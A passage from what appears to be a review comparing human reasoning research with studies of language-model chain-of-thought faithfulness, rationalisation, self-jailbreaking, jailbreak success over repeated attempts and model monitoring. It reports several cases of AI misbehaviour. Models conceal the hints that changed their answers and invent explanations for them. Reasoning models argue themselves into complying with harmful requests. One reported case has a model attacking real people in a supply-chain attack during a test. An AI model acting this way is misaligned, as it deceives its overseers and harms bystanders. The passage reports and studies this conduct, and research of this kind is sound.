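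Correct reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer, either. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested models over eight rounds of pushback. Among those that were good at reasoning, the most common failure was that the chain of thought stayed correct and ended with the right option, but the model then gave the user the wrong one. The man in the Spanish lottery scam similarly kept paying after he had established that it was a fraud, though unlike the models he had the hope of a prize.

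### Deceptive pages and impressive statistics

Web pages can mislead without giving any instructions. "Dark patterns" are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, often by hiding the alternative or wearing them down with repeated requests. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tests how agents that browse the web respond to them. The agents it compares differ in how they plan, act and store information, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Time to think should help a person who is willing to look for the hidden option, but an agent might reason at length about only the options it has been shown.

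Research on misleading sources has got further. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models an office message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source backed its figure with statistics that could not be genuine. In one version, the survey covered 2,400 customers and the 95% confidence interval ran from 74.97% to 75.03%. The real width for a survey of that size would be about

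2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, nearly 60 times wider.

The models identified the problem at least 95% of the time when asked to review that claim by itself, but mostly ignored it in the thread. Averaged over three subjects, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. The students at Nijmegen also overlooked bad evidence in a text that read well, but nobody had shown that they could recognise the flaws when asked to look for them.

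Telling the models to think carefully and evaluate every source critically had almost no effect. The researchers then tried a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. They concluded that it produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also tended to trust the valid ones less. Their figures look more favourable to the checklist than that conclusion suggests. On their scale, 0 means a model's estimate follows the other sources and 1 means it follows the source with the statistics.

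| Model | Instruction | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Checklist | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Checklist | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checklist | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The models became more suspicious, but also better at distinguishing good evidence from bad. The gap widened in the other three models too. The checklist is unrealistic, as Pradhan and Goley say, because nobody knows in advance which flaw a deceiver will leave. But it helped, while a general instruction to think carefully didn't, as the human evidence would predict.

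Models often endorsed the source even after noticing the problem. In the customer example, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15% of its chains of thought and still endorsed the source in 65% of those. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its chains of thought and still endorsed the source in about half of those. In one such case, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and wrote that something seemed off, then decided to give the analysis significant weight.

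## Motivated reasoning and rationalisation in language models

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a statistic suspicious and then gave it significant weight anyway, its chain of thought read like a person looking for a way to keep a conclusion. Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether the model was doing that. They also need to know what it would have answered without the influence in question, and whether its stated reasons affected its answer.

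These experiments show that models often justify an answer with reasons that did not determine it. Models resemble people much less closely in the standard human experiments on motivated reasoning.

### What could stand in for a motive

To study motivated reasoning in people reading about a gun ban, experimenters can ask them about their political party and opinions. Nobody has shown that a language model wants anything, so researchers introduce something that favours one answer and observe how it affects the model's reasoning.

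The source of bias in a model's reasoning is often a hint in the prompt, such as a note that an expert thinks the answer is C. It can also be an opinion the user has stated, or a persona, which is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to vary the user's political identity, the user's opinion and the model's persona separately. Training can also instil a habit that the model brings to every conversation.

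Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish unfaithful reasoning from motivated reasoning. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what determined the answer. Reasoning is motivated if it is slanted towards a conclusion fixed in advance. A model could faithfully write down a slanted argument, as a sincere partisan would, and a monitor reading it would see the real reasoning and still be misled. Experiments with hints mostly test faithfulness, although some researchers describe the results as motivated reasoning.

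### Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. For example, a model might answer B to a chemistry question, then switch to C after reading that a professor favours C, while its chain of thought argues for C using only chemistry. Someone reading that reasoning could not tell that the hint had changed the answer.

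In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Miles Turpin and colleagues influenced models' answers with cues such as an expert's suggestion, and the models' explanations left out the cues.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

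Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 70% of them. This rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

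The table shows the results for each hint. The last column comes from a second method, a keyword search, with a panel of three other models used for unclear cases.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 54% | 97% |
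| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

The judge found that models least often acknowledged the two influences that would also sway a person in conversation, an expert's opinion and a wish to be consistent. But the keyword search and the judge gave very different results for the hint that cited a professor. The search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a chain of thought mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently, the search would probably count it and the judge would not.

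The percentages are hard to compare between studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek R1 was 75%, almost twice the earlier one, and he attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did.

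### Is an omitted hint always a false account?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, but it may accurately describe the influences it includes.

In one study, replacing chains of thought that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In those cases, the text affected the answer even though it left out the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which the hint slightly biases many steps and the effect builds up without any step being obviously wrong.

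Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions. They take this as a sign that the model had merely left the professor out of its shorter account. It is not very reassuring, though. If the model mentioned the professor in only 13% of its attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

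1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 89%

and someone checking a model's work normally sees one attempt. For hints in attached data or visual markings, extra attempts hardly helped, which by Zaman and Srivastava's own argument looks like real unfaithfulness.

Their main point still seems right. A chain of thought that omits a hint leaves out something important, but the omission doesn't show that the rest is invented. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to find out whether it had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

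### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are activations, the w's are weights learnt from labelled examples, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If a probe can predict a model's answer from activations recorded before the first word of reasoning, the model was already leaning towards that answer.

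In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a more flexible probe on three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B). They asked each question with and without a hint. They labelled the reasoning "motivated" if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept its own different answer. They then kept only the cases in which the chain of thought didn't mention the hint.

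Models resisted most on algebra problems and switched far more often on common-sense questions. As in the earlier tests, they held out best when there was something definite to check.

A motivated answer and an aligned one can't be told apart by the answer alone, because both match the hint. Probes applied at the end of the chain of thought distinguished them better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole text. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5 nano.

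In a harder test, the early probes had to distinguish motivated cases from all others, including resistant ones. They scored between 65% and 82% on AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen motivated case than to a randomly chosen other case. Guessing would score 50%. The model's lean was detectable before it reasoned, but far from settled in every case. A larger monitor might also have extracted more information from the text than GPT-5 nano did.

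Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how accurately a probe could identify which option the hint had favoured. In one example, where the hint given to Qwen3-8B was an expert's suggestion, the probe's accuracy was 99% early in the chain of thought, fell in the middle to close to the 25% expected from guessing, and was back up to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint, without ever mentioning it, as it approached its answer.

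*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about late probes, which may just pick up what the model has already written. If the chain of thought has argued for C, the activations will reflect C. This can't fully explain the results here, because the probes could usually recover the hinted option even when the model went on to choose another.

### Some decisions form early and others late

Other studies have predicted decisions more successfully. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether two small reasoning models would use a software tool or reply directly. Just before the reasoning began, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 90% for both models on both sets of tasks.

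Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, got similar results for yes-or-no questions with five older models that write out reasoning when asked but have no special training in it. The AUC was above 90% for most questions about sport, anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, but only 69% to 88% for logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on the logical deduction problems, so the models were presumably working out part of the answer as they wrote.

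In *Why2Speak*, the decision formed even later. Three-quarters of the way through the chain of thought, a probe did no better than a prediction from the text alone, with an AUC of 64% to 68%. At the end of the chain, the probe's AUC reached 98%.

The timing of the decision therefore depends on the task. Deciding early is a problem when the answer is wrong and the reasoning rationalises it, but it isn't a fault in itself. Someone asked whether Lionel Messi plays football knows the answer before explaining it, and De Neys argues that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem often do too.

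### Reasons for a decision someone else made

Researchers can create that situation by steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average activations before decisions to use a tool (μ₁) and before decisions not to (μ₀), and then added a multiple of the difference:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here h is the model's normal activation, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the decisions of Qwen3-4B, a small model.

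| Direction of the push | Set of tasks | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards using a tool | When2Call | 62% | 29% |
| Towards using a tool | BFCL | 53% | 27% |
| Away from using a tool | When2Call | 49% | 18% |
| Away from using a tool | BFCL | 26% | 20% |

Reasoning made the model easier to push in all four comparisons, the opposite of what we would expect if the chain of thought worked as a check. This may be because the researchers kept pushing while the model reasoned, so a longer chain of thought gave the push more reasoning to influence. A push based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

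In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Without the push, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other models judged the When2Call reversals towards tool use and agreed on how to describe 58 of them. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen3-4B had made up facts, settings or user wishes to support the new decision.

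Cox and colleagues saw the same thing. One model wrote that Messi was a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being steered towards. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. However, when they tried steering a reasoning model, its answers rarely changed, so not every reasoning model is as easily influenced as Qwen3-4B.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the chain of thought giving a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others were absurd, such as hatred of humans. The inserted sentence reduced how often the models included the obvious choice from more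 than 99% of the time to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

So the chain of thought influenced the models' answers. But when Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models seldom gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Admitted a plausible reason | Admitted an absurd reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 1% |

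Instead, the models typically gave a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. This resembles choice blindness, in which people explained choices they had never made. Those people had no way to see the trick, but Qwen3-235B evidently still had access to the inserted text, because it usually admitted the plausible reasons. Its reluctance to admit the absurd ones may come from training that discourages hateful remarks. Activation patterns that the researchers associate with sycophancy and deception were also strong when the models invented their explanations.

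### Models that argue themselves into complying

In those experiments, somebody interfered with the model or its prompt. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that models talked themselves out of refusing without any such interference, after harmless training in subjects such as mathematics and code.

Researchers gave 313 clearly harmful requests, without tricks or pressure, to ordinary models and to reasoning models built from them. The ordinary models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models with between 60% and 95%. The threshold for compliance was fairly strict, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). The increase appeared in several families of open models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

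The chain of thought contained at least one sentence arguing for compliance on grounds the user had not given in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It leaves much of the increase unexplained, and some of these models may simply have become more compliant.

The reasoning models could still identify harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they had identified the request as harmful or illegal in their chain of thought.

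It's not obvious whether the arguments caused the compliance or merely accompanied it. To find out, Yong and Bach examined the activations of s1.1-7B, a model trained on only 1,000 worked problems. At the end of the user's request, before any reasoning, its activations already pointed strongly towards compliance, whereas those of the model it was built from pointed towards refusal. This looks like rationalisation, because the inclination to comply came before the reasons for it.

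But the arguments had an effect of their own. In 102 cases, the researchers had the model rewrite a self-jailbreaking sentence until the argument was gone. The original sentences had raised their measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered their measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten ones changed both by 0.2 or less. When the researchers used steering to raise perceived harm again, the model refused more often. The model thus seems to have started with a leaning and strengthened it by arguing, rather like the Swedish participants whose opinions shifted further when they had to defend answers that weren't theirs.

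A small amount of safety training largely fixed the problem. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, and it refused more than 95% of harmful requests without doing worse in mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, so the model often argued for complying and then refused anyway. Methods such as deliberative alignment already include this kind of training, so the high compliance rates mainly apply to models trained without it.

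### Rewards that conflict with stated principles

Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to reward Llama 3 8B for one type of answer, such as always recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then tested it with a list of principles that called for the opposite, such as choosing the greatest long-term benefit. In other versions, they rewarded the later payoff, the safe option, the risky option or compliance with harmful requests.

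Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less. More and more of their reasoning reinterpreted the principles or played down the conflict, and they rarely ignored the principles outright. One model chose the immediate payoff over the long-term benefit, reasoning that the benefit might not be needed in a year.

The tests with safe and risky options are especially good evidence that the reward determined the conclusion and the model then found arguments for it. A model rewarded for caution found reasons why principles that called for risk allowed it to be cautious, and a model rewarded for taking risks did the reverse.

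Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers rated 50 examples, and the two ratings were within a point of each other in 46. But the study used a single small model, ran each experiment once and had only about 60 test questions per task. In most of the tasks, the prompt told the model to give the answer it judged right before going through the principles, which may encourage it to make up reasons afterwards. When Howe and Carroll removed that instruction, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less steadily.

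Reasoning of this kind can also mislead another model whose job is to check it.

### Repeating the human experiments

None of these studies used materials from psychology experiments on people. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the texts and questions from four published experiments on American political opinion, which had 8,558 human participants in total. The models had no persona in the main test.

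In the first experiment, people read about an energy law. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not change much. The second experiment tested whether politicised claims about fracking and carbon nanotubes reduced support for these technologies, and whether warnings and corrections counteracted the claims. The third and fourth varied how divided the parties appeared to be on topics including oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts.

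Pate and colleagues compared models with people using Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of experimental conditions and asks whether people and the model put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers to be compared on all four experiments.

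| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Drilling and immigration | Tax cuts and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The best match was GPT-4o mini on the energy law, with a tau of 0.53. If we ignore ties, this means it put about 76% of pairs in the same order as people did. Mistral 8x7B also matched people moderately well on that law, at 0.42. Most of the other correlations were too weak to distinguish from chance. The only reasoning model in the table, o3-mini, did no better overall than the other two.

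Models came closer to people when they rated arguments. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, six of the seven models with enough answers agreed moderately with people about which side had the stronger case, but none did in the experiment on tax cuts and education. People's opinions closely followed their own ratings of the arguments, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments. The correlations for o3-mini were 0.67 and 0.66, and most other models were less consistent.

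The poor match may reflect the test more than the models. Telling people to justify their party affiliation reminds them of a loyalty that a model without a persona doesn't have. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats where the original results were split by party, because most models lean left. The models were also small or fairly old, and most answered with only a number. Still, asking for reasons didn't produce a match, and neither did giving models realistic demographic profiles in the fracking experiment.

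### Models with political personas

Other researchers have found something closer to human partisanship when they gave models political personas. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of how models respond to Spanish party leaders, reports that Saloni Dash and colleagues found such models judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity. It also cites work in which left- and right-leaning personas moved apart in the persuasive messages they endorsed. Pate and colleagues acknowledge that such results differ from theirs and suggest that any motivation in a model may depend heavily on the persona.

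However, a persona is a weak substitute for a motive. A model told to answer as a conservative has learnt from its training text how conservatives respond, so a biased evaluation may just be imitation. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against taking such results as evidence that models have stable political identities or beliefs.

Some political cues change models' judgments even when the models have not been assigned a persona. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* cites experiments in which adding a party label to a statement changed the sentiment models found in it, and naming a news outlet changed how biased they judged an unaltered article to be. These results resemble the human tendency to judge a message by its source, although an outlet's name is also fair evidence about an article.

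### Is "motivated" the right word?

Kunda's account of motivated reasoning depends on people wanting a conclusion, and none of these experiments shows that a model wants anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentions people attribute to them. Mirtaheri and Belkin call reasoning motivated whenever a hint changes the model's answer to the hinted option, so their definition doesn't require the model to have intentions.

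That can happen for perfectly good reasons. Suppose a model gives option B a 50% chance of being right and option C 20%, with the rest split between A and D. It then reads that an expert favours C. If such experts are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, each wrong option gets named 6.7% of the time. The chance that C is right becomes

0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.067) ≈ 75%

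The model should switch to C. Its explanation would still be misleading if it left out the expert, but the switch would be based on evidence rather than a wish. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made the same objection to experiments on human partisans.

There is also a difference in how much the reasons matter. In Kunda's account, people need a convincing reason to believe what they want. Hao and colleagues' models left Einstein and the other obvious choices off their lists about as readily for an absurd reason as for a plausible one, and DeepSeek R1 did so more readily. (The absurd reasons were also worded more forcefully, which may have helped.)

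The case for calling a model's reasoning "motivated" rests on the interpretationist position in philosophy. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a model can want something without having a feeling of wanting. The paper adds that the field has no systematic way yet to test whether attributing beliefs to models predicts what they will do in new situations.

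Howe and Carroll's models come closest to passing such a test. If we say that one of them "wants" the immediate payoff, we can predict what it will recommend on new questions and which of its principles it will explain away, so "motivated" seems a reasonable shorthand. For a model that follows a hint or a steering push, "rationalisation" is the safer word, because it requires only that the stated reasons didn't produce the decision.

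## Where people and language models differ

People do worse at some tasks when they think in words. For example, people who describe a face they have just seen become worse at picking it out from similar ones. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six such tasks from the psychological literature to test how well human findings about deliberation predict what chain of thought does to a model. The table shows how GPT-4o did.

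| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether strings of letters follow hidden rules | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Finding the same face among five | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Noticing that two statements contradict each other | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in two tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
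| Choosing the best of four apartments | 80% | 87% |

(The figures for contradictions come from the largest of three sets of sentences, and those for apartments from the choices with the clearest winner.)

The harm carried over to models in the first three tasks but generally not in the last three. Liu and colleagues had predicted this split, reasoning that a human result should carry over only if whatever hampers people also hampers models. Words are a poor way for either people or models to capture a face or the pattern in a string of letters. In the vehicle task, reasoning encourages both to look for a general rule, and the exceptions break that rule.

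The apartment task was hard for people because they had to remember 48 statements about the apartments, each shown for one second, whereas the models had every statement in the prompt. People do better on the cup task if they imagine tilting the cups, but a model probably has no such physical intuition for reasoning to disrupt.

The contradiction task matters most for manipulation, because a scammer wants a victim who spots a problem to explain it away. People who first explained how two contradictory statements could both be true became worse at noticing the contradiction. Liu and colleagues say this effect did not carry over to models because most of them were close to guessing without reasoning, so they had little accuracy to lose. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest accuracy without reasoning, fell from 73% to 68% when it reasoned, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 63% to 59%. Models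 that are good enough at the task may therefore be vulnerable to the same effect.

The method seems to find real weaknesses. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought, and chain of thought hurt performance significantly more often in theirs. They don't claim that people and models work in the same way, and they concede that adapting the tasks for models may have removed the human effect in the three tasks where it didn't carry over.

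Newer models show similarly mixed effects. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was given one worked example and got 90% right without reasoning and 82% with it. Reasoning made little difference to Gemma4-31B. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt on some questions about simple physics, where the first answer was sometimes correct. Findings about people are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for problems in models, but each depends on conditions that may not hold for a model.

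### Believing a lie and complying with a request

Most of the human studies measured whether people believed something false. But a jailbreak succeeds if the model complies, even if it correctly classifies the request as harmful.

A language model can say that an action would harm people and still take it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model targeted real people who had nothing to do with it, attempting a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the targets rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports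 similar results in models from other companies.

This case shows that a model can correctly answer a question about harm and then act against that answer, although it wasn't manipulation because nobody had tricked the model. The models that reasoned their way to harmful answers after training in mathematics could also usually recognise the requests as harmful.

This weakens the results on false headlines in particular. Extra time helped people tell true from false, but for a model that is only part of the job. Suppose a model recognises 90% of harmful requests and refuses 80% of those it recognises, and complies with all the rest. It complies with

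1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%

of harmful requests. If more reasoning raises recognition to 99%, compliance falls only to 21%. Raising the refusal rate for recognised requests to 95% would do more, bringing compliance down to 14.5% with no improvement in recognition at all. The figures are invented, but a developer would need to know which of the two reasoning improves.

The closest human evidence is the experiment with the fake lottery letter. Some people were willing to call a number they thought belonged to a scam, and instructions about how to read the letter didn't clearly help. This is less encouraging than the results for headlines, and probably more relevant to jailbreaks. Prompt injection can resemble either judging headlines or responding to the letter, since a model may mistake an attacker's instruction for its user's, or may recognise where it came from and follow it anyway.

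### Who decides how long to think

People think less when they are hurried or tired, but an email that demands a reply within the hour doesn't directly shorten a model's reasoning. The developer or user limits how long the model can reason, and it can produce thousands of words of reasoning well before the hour is up.

The time-pressure experiments with emails, websites and headlines therefore provide little evidence about a model running normally. The unhurried participants in Jones and colleagues' study spent about 20 seconds on each email, so the results also don't show what happens when someone thinks for far longer than usual, as a model can. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

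Developers also don't fully control how much a model reasons. According to the same survey, models sometimes go on reasoning after an instruction to answer directly. Attackers have also found ways to make models reason too little or to trap them in needless reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current models are not robust enough against either kind of attack.

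Another difference may favour models. On De Neys's theory, a convincing message may never prompt people to deliberate, whereas a reasoning model often deliberates anyway. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning even about sentences chosen to be easy. Such a model is less likely to respond to a polished phishing email without deliberating, although it may deliberate about how to reply and not about whether the email is genuine.

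### The manipulator writes part of the context

A person can sleep on a scammer's offer or discuss it with a friend who never heard the sales pitch. By the next morning, the scammer's exact words have faded. A model usually has to decide within a single context, the text available to it at the time. If an attacker wrote some of that text, it stays there word for word while the model reasons.

Pradhan and Goley's experiment with impossible statistics shows why more reasoning may not be enough in that position. They ran four of their models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, a source with impossible numbers had almost as much influence as one with a plausible description of its methods, while a source with a specious description had almost none. So turning reasoning on did not stop the models from being influenced by impossible numbers.

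A manipulator can also choose which options the model considers. Someone who asks an assistant whether to pay a fake invoice today or tomorrow, for example, has left out the option of not paying. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. The models often started from the answers given and looked for a way to justify one of them. They were better at resisting wrong options when they had to work out an answer before matching it to an option.

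This weakens the human evidence for getting a second opinion, which looked stronger than the evidence for thinking longer. A model can't benefit from a second opinion unless someone builds one into the system. Developers often build in something similar. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warns that many of the properties that make such review effective are weakening.

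If the reviewing model reads the attacker's text, the attacker can try to persuade it too. But if it sees only the proposed action, such as a payment to a new account, it may not have enough information to object. People face the same problem when they describe a suspicious call to a relative, though the relative has usually not spoken to the scammer.

### Identity, desire and training

Partisan bias in people seems to come partly from loyalty and desire, whereas a model's biases come from its training. The findings on motivated numeracy, which are uncertain even for people, are therefore a poor guide to how more reasoning will affect a model's biases.

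Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, built on the finding by Liu and colleagues that reasoning disrupts learning from statistical patterns. Stereotypes may come from such patterns, because certain groups and traits often appear together in what people read and hear. If so, reasoning should weaken stereotypes.

In one test, the model had to label each word in a list about careers and families with either "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means it followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no overall leaning. Across 15 stereotypes, switching on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though those are different models. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

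Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social meaning. "Cause" is a neutral word, but it tends to appear near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness", while "restore" tends to appear near words for good things. The models had learned these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them. If reasoning generally suppressed learned associations, it should have weakened these as well as the social ones.

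Their explanation is that reasoning leads a model to apply the values its developers emphasised in training. Developers train models to avoid racial and gender stereotypes, but presumably not to avoid bias involving the word "cause". This is an inference, because they could not inspect the training, but it would also explain the difference between companies. It would mean that reasoning protects a model best against the kinds of manipulation its developer has already taught it to resist.

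Unlike a voter's loyalties, a model can be retrained, which is an advantage. Training on a few dozen examples of reasoning about safety largely stopped one small model from using its reasoning to justify harmful answers. But a result about one model may not apply to a competitor's model, or to the next version of the same one, while psychologists can hope that a result from one group of people will apply to others for decades.

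### One attempt or a hundred

Someone attacking a model can keep starting new conversations, in which the model normally has no record of the previous attempts. Suppose that reasoning cuts the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 1%, and that the attempts are independent. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

| Attempts | Without reasoning (5% each) | With reasoning (1% each) |
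|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99% |

An 80% reduction in risk per attempt is far better than anything in the human experiments, yet an attacker who tries 100 times still probably succeeds. Reasoning means the attacker needs about five times as many attempts on average. That is worthwhile if attempts cost money or the developer suspends accounts after a few attempts, but not if the attacker can automate the work and keep trying for hours.

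Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from each failure, which makes success more likely than the table suggests. A model may also refuse some requests every time, and for those the table overstates the risk. The time needed to get past a model's safeguards is a more practical measure. A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets round a model's safety rules in general, rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still find some way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

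Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If a company has 1,000 employees who each have a 1% chance of falling for an email, about ten of them will. With 1,000 copies of one model, an attacker may find a prompt that works on nearly all of them. If only one prompt in 100 works, the average risk would be the same 1%, but the losses would come all at once. Models' outputs are partly random, so real cases lie between these extremes.

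Buying models from different companies may help less than hoped. *CogGym* (2026), which repeats published psychology experiments with models as participants, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments. This suggests that models from different companies can share blind spots, though it isn't evidence about jailbreaks.

The human studies mostly report averages, such as the 68% of headlines that people judge correctly. These help predict how well the next reader will do, but an attacker who can try repeatedly cares more about the worst answer the model will ever give.

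### High scores that hide unreliable answers

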